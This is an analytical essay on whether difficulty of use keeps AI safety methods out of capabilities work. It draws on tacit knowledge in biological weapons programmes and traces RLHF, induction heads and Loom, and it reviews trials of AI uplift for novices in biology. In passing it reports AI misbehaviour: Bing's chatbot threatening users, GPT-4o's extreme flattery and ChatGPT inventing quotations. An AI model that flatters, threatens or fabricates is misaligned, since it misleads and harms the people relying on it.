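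James Revill and Catherine Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, divided tacit knowledge more finely, using categories from Collins, who had studied the TEA laser. "Weak" tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps because they don't want to or it isn't practical. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have to learn by doing. "Collective" tacit knowledge develops when experts from different fields work together. The knowledge missing from Loom's documentation is mostly of the weak kind. Using software takes hardly any of the manual skill that is a large part of laboratory work.

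Vogel's fieldwork shows that a publication can obscure the need for such skill. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had rebuilt a virus from its published genetic sequence, and many people feared that others could now do the same by following the published procedures. According to Tucker, Vogel found that the team had relied heavily on intuitive skills built up over years, as well as on written procedures.

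People who judge the risks of research can easily miss how much it depends on tacit knowledge. An American advisory board had to decide whether two bird flu studies were too dangerous to publish. An article from the Belfer Center at Harvard says that the board could not assess the tacit knowledge behind them. One study had taken ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the paper describing it was eight pages long. Important details came out at a meeting of flu virus researchers, and the board then dropped its objection to publication. Someone who wants to know how hard a safety tool is to use should likewise ask its users and watch a newcomer try it before trusting an impression from the manual.

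After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy but later concluded that it was a mistake at some institutes, because it kept whole teams together on similar work and so preserved the communal knowledge that a new weapons programme would need most. She thought helping people move to other fields would have been safer.

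### Kits and automation

Other researchers expect technology to remove the need for most of this skill. This gradual fall in the tacit knowledge that people need to use a technology is called *de-skilling*. Christopher Chyba, a Princeton scientist, expected companies to automate genetic techniques and hide their inner workings until people with basic training could use them. This has already happened to some methods that once needed specialists, and advanced high school students now use a few of them. The founders of synthetic biology, a field that tries to make biology easier to engineer, wanted to go further and build organisms from standard parts. Gautam Mukunda and two colleagues called this "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

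*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) argues that such descriptions confuse the field's ambitions with its achievements. It compares synthetic biology to aircraft manufacturing. Engineers build planes from standard, well-understood parts, but this doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly one. Standard parts reduce the need for some craft skills, but the work still takes large teams, expensive equipment and people who can find out what went wrong.

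They also drew on studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition. The teams were supposed to mix disciplines, but students with training in biology did most of the laboratory work. One student without that training planned to do some too, but gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. The biological parts the teams worked with were often unreliable. These studies date from around 2010, so they are better evidence of how slowly early promises came true than of what students can do today.

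Predictions of de-skilling have failed before. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who studied attempts between 1925 and 1955 to breed new plants by mutating them with radiation and chemicals. Supporters promised that amateur gardeners could soon do this at home. Breeders did produce new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took up the methods as promised.

Revill and Jefferson took a middle position. They thought that better communications technology had partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, but that people who ignored the rest would misjudge the threat. An editorial in Nature (2014) emphasised the erosion and treated their article as evidence that access to tacit knowledge in biology was spreading. Online videos make both views plausible. Since 2006 one scientific journal has published films of laboratory techniques. Tucker took this as a sign that written instructions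 leave out too much, but anyone who learns from a film no longer has to visit the laboratory.

If synthetic biology still required a lot of tacit knowledge, outsiders would find it hard to misuse, but its founders would not have made biology easy to engineer. Making it easier to engineer would also have made it easier for outsiders to misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls this the "synthetic biology/engineering conundrum". Builders of safety tools face the same dilemma whenever they improve an interface.

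### The dispute over AI guidance

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that people should stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They thought AI companies' safety assessments relied too much on this barrier and so underestimated the danger.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Brent and McKelvey's argument starts from the definition of tacit knowledge, under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They divided what looks like one mysterious skill into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or dealing with an unexpected problem. They argued that people can describe each ability in words, and that a language model can therefore give guidance on it.

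Their main historical example is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training. By 2011 he had completed a demanding technical project on his own, mostly with information from the internet. They also questioned three language models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the models' answers accurate.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier without a teacher, but it doesn't show that there was no barrier. By his own account, the man had to adapt instructions to his circumstances and fix one problem after another, which is how people usually acquire tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey also chose someone who succeeded, and people who gave up on similar projects rarely leave a record. His project involved chemistry, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty of biological weapons to the unpredictability of living things. Brent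 and McKelvey don't accept that the biological work would be more complex.

The conversations with language models are evidence about the quality of the advice, but testing whether a beginner could follow it requires trials with real beginners. Models have improved greatly since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and AI agents can operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment. Some developers have added stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help beginners. The report still describes the effect on the actual risk as very uncertain.

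Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had answered arguments of this kind before the RAND paper appeared. She told Hear This Idea that a new tool may speed up one part of the work but creates new problems elsewhere. When something fails, the user has to work out whether the tool is at fault or they made a mistake, and an inexperienced person can't tell. She said one of her former students had found that the PCR machine, Dennis's example of a skill that became a product, automated only the temperature changes, and that people still had to solve the problems that came up. Users of ready-made laboratory kits also ask each other for help online, but a solution from one laboratory often doesn't work in another.

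She thought that AI would be no different. Her example was a nuclear weapons expert who asked ChatGPT about his own views. The answer sounded right but included invented quotations and testimony to Congress that he had never given. He noticed because he knew the facts, but a beginner would not have noticed. The interviewer suggested that this might only slow people down while they learned to use the new tools. She replied that she couldn't rule out someone eventually using AI to make a biological weapon, and that she wanted analysts to estimate how much a given tool helps a given user.

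Her argument is more convincing for machines and kits than for language models. A kit can't help when it fails, but someone using a language model can describe the failure and ask what went wrong, so the model supplies some of the expertise that the new tool requires. In a laboratory, the user still has to notice what matters and report it correctly, which may take experience. Software users have much less to report, because an AI agent can read the error message, change the code and run it again. The ChatGPT example is also several years old, although a user who can't judge an answer is still at a disadvantage when the model is wrong.

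### Problems with the evidence

Five programmes are too few to separate the effects of the roughly eight factors in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework, which include management style, political support, foreign help and location. Several factors were unfavourable in each failed programme, so different combinations could explain the same results. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery wanted a table comparing every programme on every factor, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought that this might oversimplify how the factors affected one another.

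Hymans, whose study of nuclear programmes blamed bad management, liked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but found its idea of success too vague. He noted that she counts South Africa's programme as a failure, although it did its main task of supplying weapons for assassinations. He also pointed to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which showed that a programme could be very dangerous years before it had what she would call a weapon.

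Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was so badly organised. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped, because scientists far from Moscow could avoid interference, while the few scientists in Iraq could not. She replied that the security service and the Communist Party were present in every Soviet facility, and credited a few directors and politicians who had overcome the system. One former director told her that he had protected his staff from political pressure and encouraged them to talk to each other and to foreign scientists. Under both explanations, the best work came from places that escaped some of the usual controls.

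Some successes may also have stayed secret. Outsiders knew very little about the enormous Soviet programme until one of its scientists defected in 1989. Much of what is known about South Africa's programme emerged after apartheid, when the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held a public hearing on it (ISS, *Biological Weapons Convention*, 2014). A small, well-run programme that never used its weapons might have escaped notice. According to an article published by the CIA, much is still unknown about what drives these threats and how they apply to particular groups. The evidence therefore shows that money and materials did not guarantee success, but not how long a capable, well-organised group would take to succeed.

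### What carries over to AI research tools

Capabilities researchers work under almost the opposite conditions. Their work is legal, so their employers can advertise for the best people and pay them well. They work in large teams, can ask colleagues for help, and meet researchers from other companies at conferences. AI companies keep secrets too, and some probably lose useful ideas as a result, but few of their researchers have to hide what their job is. The decades that weapons scientists needed are therefore a poor guide to how long a safety tool would stay out of capabilities work.

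Prior experience also helps capabilities researchers more than it helped weapons scientists. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, skill with one organism is of little use with another, so a weapons programme that switched organisms had to start again. Capabilities researchers who take up a safety tool rarely have to start again, because they have much of the same training as its intended users.

Difficulty is most likely to work as a safeguard when a tool needs communal knowledge. If using the tool well took a group of people with different skills who had worked together for years, a company could not get that ability by hiring one of them. But several of the largest AI companies have their own safety teams. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that knowledge spreads best when people work close together and can move between teams, and a company with both safety and capabilities researchers provides those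 conditions.

Making tools hard to use may do more to keep out isolated amateurs, who have no colleagues to ask. These amateurs resemble the members of Aum Shinrikyo more than the scientists of the American programme. But they could do little capabilities work even with easy tools.

Secrecy could handicap safety researchers as it does weapons programmes. Conjecture's policy restricts what its staff know about one another's projects, much as the Soviet programme limited what each institute knew. Conjecture had good reasons for the policy, and its staff have no cause to fear the punishment that led Soviet scientists to fake results. But a researcher there may still be stuck on a problem that a colleague on another project has already solved. A difficult tool makes this worse, because its users have more to learn and secrecy leaves them fewer people to learn from.

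## What happened to safety methods and tools after release

Weapons programmes are only an analogy for AI research. Safety researchers have been releasing methods and software for years, and some of these have had time to spread.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most commercially successful method to come from alignment research. A language model writes several answers to a question, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Alignment researchers wanted a method like this because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing down what makes it good.

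Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training an AI on human judgements would be too expensive to be practical. A 2017 prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to expand. In 2018, Christiano's colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which had to build a lot of software for training big models and finished its first project in 2019. Another group at OpenAI later applied the results to products, and the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

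RLHF was hard to use for years, but it still ended up in capabilities work because the safety researchers working on it removed the difficulty themselves. They needed the method to work before they could study anything more ambitious, and their employer sold access to language models.

Other companies were slower. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system. DeepMind had two months earlier described a chatbot that learned from human feedback, but Irving had moved there and was a senior researcher on the project. As with the TEA laser, the skill seems to have moved with people. ChatGPT's success gave rivals a much stronger reason to learn it, and by July 2023 Meta had released chat models trained with RLHF.

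Early in 2023 Christiano defended the work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. Harder alignment methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same ingredients, and he thought it would be difficult to make progress on them without getting basic RLHF to work. He also thought RLHF had added little to capabilities, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. He argued that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer, which is close to AtillaYasar's argument about discourse lag. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

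Habryka thought this was much too low. He believed RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano replied that much of the excitement came from a convenient chat window and from people noticing all at once how far the models had come. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on good examples and a later one trained with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest.

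The disagreement between Habryka and Christiano shrank when they compared definitions. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought it was more like eight to sixteen. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figure for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

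Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, differed from ChatGPT in too many ways to show whether a commercial chatbot needed RLHF. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka took the chatbot's behaviour as a sign that such a product was not commercially viable without it. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Bing's chatbot also searched the web, which ChatGPT could not yet do.

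Christiano found one criticism fairly compelling. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. If so, the commercial benefits of their work came before much of the safety benefit they were working toward.

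### Induction heads and H3

RLHF spread as a working method, along with people who knew how to run it. Interpretability research has also influenced capabilities work through a published idea, without any software.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, a kind that continues patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and the model later reaches "Ms" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ms" and makes the token that followed it, "Okafor", more likely. This takes two heads working in sequence. The first marks each token with information about the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find the token that came after the earlier "Ms".

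Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic thought that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. The ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the induction heads formed at the same time. They had strong causal evidence for the heads' role in small models with only attention layers, but in large models the evidence that the heads account for most of in-context learning was only correlational. Part of their motive was safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear abruptly during training.

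Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve a rival to the transformer. With attention, the computing needed grows with the square of a text's length, because the model compares every token with every earlier one. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary, or state, which it updates at each token:

*x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = *C x*ᵢ + *D u*ᵢ

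Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state, *y*ᵢ is the output, and the model learns the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in training. These models were in principle faster on long texts, but they were worse at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues turned the behaviour of an induction head into a test. The model reads a string of random letters that contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In a similar test, associative recall, the model reads several pairs of symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair and has to give the second. The two existing state space models they tried did badly on the induction test and better, but not perfectly, on associative recall.

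They then designed a layer called H3 to pass both tests. It makes three transformed copies of its input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The inner state space model, SSM_shift, remembers the last few tokens, so it can detect that the marker has just gone by. The outer one, SSM_diag, stores the letter that followed and holds on to it for the rest of the text. The multiplications let the layer compare tokens, so that it brings out the stored letter when the marker returns.

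The table gives the share of test questions that small two-layer models got right, and the perplexity of larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
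| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and with two ordinary attention layers added, it outperformed it. Usability friction could not have slowed this work, because the induction test takes a sentence to explain and a few lines of code to generate. The people who used the test already knew how to build state space models and needed none of Anthropic's tools.

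H3 alarmed some alignment researchers and partly prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to write about publishing interpretability research. Chan doubted that H3 mattered much. He knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but he knew of no such advance that had held up in larger models or contributed to the best ones. He attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat clever designs. He could think of few exceptions, such as attention and better ways of encoding each token's position in the text.

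That was a reasonable view in 2023, but the design has lasted better than Chan expected. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's design with another standard part of the transformer and made what the layer remembers and forgets depend on the current token. Tri Dao had also worked on H3. Gu and Dao wrote that this mechanism built on intuition from test tasks, including induction heads. At about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

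In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a family of models that consist mostly of two kinds of layers, those of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and those that use only some of their parameters for each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that attention needs a store of past tokens that grows as the model writes, while a Mamba-2 layer keeps a state of constant size. The models therefore use only a few attention layers and run faster than similar transformers. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, about two hundred times as many as the largest H3 model.

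Induction heads therefore contributed to the development of a large commercial model, but it is less clear that they were necessary. In the table, Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but better on real text, so the tests were an imperfect guide to language ability. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 of H3, and the Nemotron models are also mixtures of this kind. Fu and colleagues also took associative recall from a different source, so they might have noticed the same weakness without Anthropic's paper. Part of H3's influence came from its software for running these models efficiently, which the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls a direct ancestor of later methods. The interpretability work probably saved Fu and colleagues some time, but nobody can say how much.

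### The dispute over interpretability's influence

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argues that interpretability has improved models, and H3 is one of his several examples. In 2013 two researchers developed a way to see which parts of a picture a network was responding to, and used it to build what was then the best image classifier. Years later, the discovery that vision models were misusing some of their tokens as storage space led to better vision models. Potts also says that close study of attention led to several basic improvements, and that research on how transformers represent a token's position helped these models read very long texts.

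In a 2023 LessWrong debate, one commenter put the effect of interpretability research on capabilities at "pretty much zero" and challenged others to name one major advance that the research had decisively influenced. Another commenter named Hyena, a successor to H3.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes engineers' informal analysis of why a network misbehaves, and by that definition interpretability contributed to almost every improvement. Most of that analysis had nothing to do with safety, so it can't count as spillover from safety research. Of Potts's examples, the state space models have the clearest link to a group that was studying networks for the sake of safety. Potts thinks interpretability has so far done little for safety itself. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour,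 and as far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the network.

The sceptical commenter proposed settling such questions by measuring how a new technique changes a model's safety scores and its general ability. A good safety technique would raise only the safety scores. This test would catch a method like RLHF if it made models more capable. It would miss the induction heads research, because Olsson and colleagues only studied existing kinds of model, and the effect on capabilities came when other people read the result.

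Citations are one way to follow results after publication. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) collected every paper from two leading language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all. They classed a paper as interpretability and analysis if it mainly tried to understand how language systems behave or work inside. Most citations to such papers came from outside the subfield. They also examined papers that the citation database marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside the subfield proposed a new method.

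Many of these methods were for purposes such as reducing bias, so not all of them were capabilities work. The most influential outside papers also depended less on interpretability. Of the 50 most cited, 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those who did not, 60% said that interpretability research gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. They considered it least relevant to engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. The heaviest readers and users of interpretability research rated its effect on progress lower than everyone else did.

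So findings cross over regularly, but mostly as background or as a source of ideas. The study is less informative about safety research, because it left out the main machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's website, where much of the mechanistic interpretability work appears. Its respondents were also mainly academics. PhD students were the largest group, and only one person had a non-research job in industry.

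### Loom and reasoning in text

Loom seems at first to have stayed within a small group because it was hard to use. According to a passage quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, its maker built it "for personal use" because the text game AI Dungeon could not save several versions of a story side by side. Players could copy a whole adventure, but the game kept no record of where the copies had branched.

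If difficulty had been the main thing keeping people away, an easier version should have attracted many more. In May 2023, about three months after *Cyborgism*, a developer called celeste released a rebuilt version of the program as an add-on for Obsidian, a note-taking application. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes it as "designed to be easier to use" than the original. The user presses two keys, and several continuations branch from the cursor.

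By February 2026, people had downloaded this version of socketteer's program 6,302 times. It had 63 downloads on its busiest day and nine in one week that February. It may have far fewer users than downloads. The developer released 59 versions, so if updates count as downloads, 106 people who installed every version would account for nearly all the downloads.

Loom comes about as close as any case on record to a test of releasing the same tool in an easy and a hard version. The easy version had few users too, which suggests that few people wanted what Loom does. Loom is most useful with base models, which continue a text, and by 2023 most people were using chatbots that answer questions. But nobody counted how many users of either version worked on safety or capabilities, and the alignment company Conjecture had its own private version, Bonsai.

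Chain-of-thought prompting, the most valuable idea that Janus explored with GPT-3, spread without Loom. *NN Inner Monologue* traces it to July 2020, when players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often do it in a made-up dialogue where a character worked through the steps. Janus was also using AI Dungeon that summer and built Loom later.

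The technique works because writing the steps down makes each one easier and gives the model a place to keep its intermediate results. This matters because a mistake in any step usually ruins the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. On a five-step problem, raising *p* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

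GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, and academic groups later rediscovered it. In 2022, worked examples with written steps raised the score of one of Google's largest models on school maths problems from 17.9% to 58.1%. By 2023, developers were routinely training models on step-by-step text. Developers now train every "reasoning" model to write a chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

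Whatever kept Loom small therefore did not stop this idea from spreading. Several groups discovered it independently, including people playing a game that needed no technical skill. Even if Janus had kept every note private, the rest of the field would probably have learned of it at about the same time.

### Who uses the released software

Most makers of interpretability software have been making it easier to use. SAELens, for example, provides code for splitting a model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers previously had to write this code themselves. nnsight lets people examine and change models that are too large for their own computers. Neuronpedia shows features in a web browser, so people can explore them without programming. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing how features influence one another as a model produces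 an answer, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version.

Anthropic has since released a tool for studying attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including an induction head that matches rhymes. When the model reached the word "gleam" in a poem, this head attended to the end of an earlier line that finished with "dream". Luger, Kamath and colleagues encourage anyone who studies attention to spend a few hours with the tool on an open model, which they think is often enough to find an interesting head. By comparison, Janus needed months to learn to steer GPT-3.

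The public release of HeadVis contains the interface and a specification for the backend, which users must supply themselves. Luger and colleagues suggest pointing Claude at the repository to write the backend, so they expect an AI model to do the hardest part of the installation. People who only want to look around can open a demo in a browser.

Anthropic kept some features in its internal version, where users can type in any sentence and see where a head attends, or choose two tokens and rank all the heads by how strongly they connect them. Luger and colleagues relied on both features to work out what one of their four heads did. It tended to attend to the item that did not belong, such as the one foreign city in a list. They tested this on 185 sentences, and when the model processed the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time.

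Outsiders therefore get a weaker tool, although a competent programmer could probably add the missing features. Anthropic has the full version and also employs capabilities researchers, so withholding features from the public does nothing to separate safety work from capabilities work inside the company.

It is much harder to find out who uses any of these tools. Download counts don't show whether users work on safety or capabilities. They can also greatly overstate the number of users, because automated tests may install the same library many times a day, or understate it, because a company can download a library once and copy it to all its staff. Contributor lists can also undercount users. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, but they are probably a small fraction of its users, and people who use it inside a company don't need to contribute anything.

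Even a complete list of users could be misleading. The invented communities in the adoption model have 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers. If a library had 600 users from safety and 400 from capabilities, it would seem to have spread almost equally to both groups. But 60% of the safety researchers would be using it and only 2% of the capabilities researchers, so its selectivity would be 30. That still wouldn't show that difficulty was responsible, because most capabilities researchers might have no use for the library.

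### What goes unrecorded

Companies have little reason to announce that a safety tool helped them build a better model. An engineer who uses an interpretability library to find a fault in a training run may tell only a few colleagues. Outsiders know so much about the early history of RLHF partly because Christiano had to defend the method. Nvidia publishes the architecture of its Nemotron models, but the companies with the strongest models say much less about theirs, so outsiders can't tell how much those models draw on H3 or interpretability.

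Published credit can overstate a paper's influence. Researchers like to present a design as the result of an insight, even when they reached it partly by trial and error, and a well-known paper on induction heads is a convenient source to cite for that insight. Published credit can also miss influence, since a company that used the same paper and published nothing would not appear in Mosbach and colleagues' data.

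It is also hard to tell why some tools never spread beyond the safety community. Outsiders may find a tool too hard to use, have no use for it, or never have heard of it. Loom's plugin helps to separate these explanations because it removed much of the difficulty and still attracted few users. Most obscure tools never get an easier version, so their obscurity is weak evidence that difficulty keeps tools out of capabilities work.

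The protection that difficulty provides can also end suddenly. At the start of 2021, more than five years after Christiano first wrote about the approach, RLHF was still a fiddly method that few people outside a handful of safety-minded teams had tried on language models. It could have served as an example of a technique that difficulty had kept out of commercial AI. Less than two years later it was part of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months.

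## Trials and field studies of AI help for unskilled users

Since ChatGPT's release, people who can't use a difficult tool have also been able to ask a chatbot for help. If a chatbot can guide beginners through work that normally takes training, a tool's difficulty will keep out only the people who don't ask for that help.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI help lets unskilled people use safety tools. The best controlled evidence comes from biology, where AI companies and governments fear that chatbots could help people make weapons, and funders have paid for a large randomised trial of this. Biology also suits the question because laboratory work takes the kind of unwritten skill that held back the biological weapons programmes, and because researchers can test a finished sample instead of relying on somebody's opinion of how well a participant did. The trials measure *uplift*, which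 is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. Since a chat interface can only give advice, the results show how far advice can replace skill.

In early 2025, people had good reason to expect AI to help unskilled users a lot. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A beginner with access to such a model could get expert advice at every step, but would still have to know what to ask and to do the work by hand.

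### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The internet-only group could watch videos and read forums but could not post questions, and the researchers blocked their access to AI.

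Participants were given five tasks, three of which together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve, but they had to find their own instructions and pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

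Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, reported the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

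The last row gives the main result, a total of nine people, five who had only the internet and four who also had AI. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four (*P* = 0.759).

This doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the trial had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 people against 31. A trial would rarely miss a difference that large. At the observed rates, however, an AI that doubled a participant's odds of finishing would produce only about ten finishers in the AI group against five in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily hide. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of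 detecting such an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished the tasks, their partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. A statistical model of how far each participant got put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis deserves less weight because Hong and colleagues chose it after low completion rates had weakened the one they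 had planned. Overall, AI seems likely to help modestly but unlikely to help a great deal.

AI helped most clearly on the cell task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. The internet group's result is at least as relevant to usability friction, because more than half of that group kept cells alive within eight weeks with no AI and no teacher. Scientists traditionally learn this from a mentor, because it depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells, and the researchers had expected beginners to struggle. By contrast, nobody in Collins's study built a TEA laser from written sources alone. Video may partly explain the difference, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

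Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more did no better on the cell task. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had already run a similar but smaller study at the Los Alamos laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the work. After a second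 attempt, the totals were four and three, and a chemical test found the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the internet group.

The AI group did better, but the trial was far too small to establish anything. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded on the first attempt in either group, dividing the ten people at random would still put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet group had access to expert help as well as the internet.

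Romero-Severson and colleagues accepted that they could not measure uplift this way, and argued that such a study is mainly useful for watching what people do. In an early version of the study, participants could show the model their equipment on camera, and the model repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants also complained that o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed the experiment down. Mistakes like the red button are mostly a problem in laboratory work, since a model can read a program's source code directly.

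### Tasks done on a computer

AI helped much more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people without biology training on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and Python skills, mostly did one longer programming task each.

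Novices answered about 5% of the problems correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues described this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. The largest gain was on a programming task, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%.

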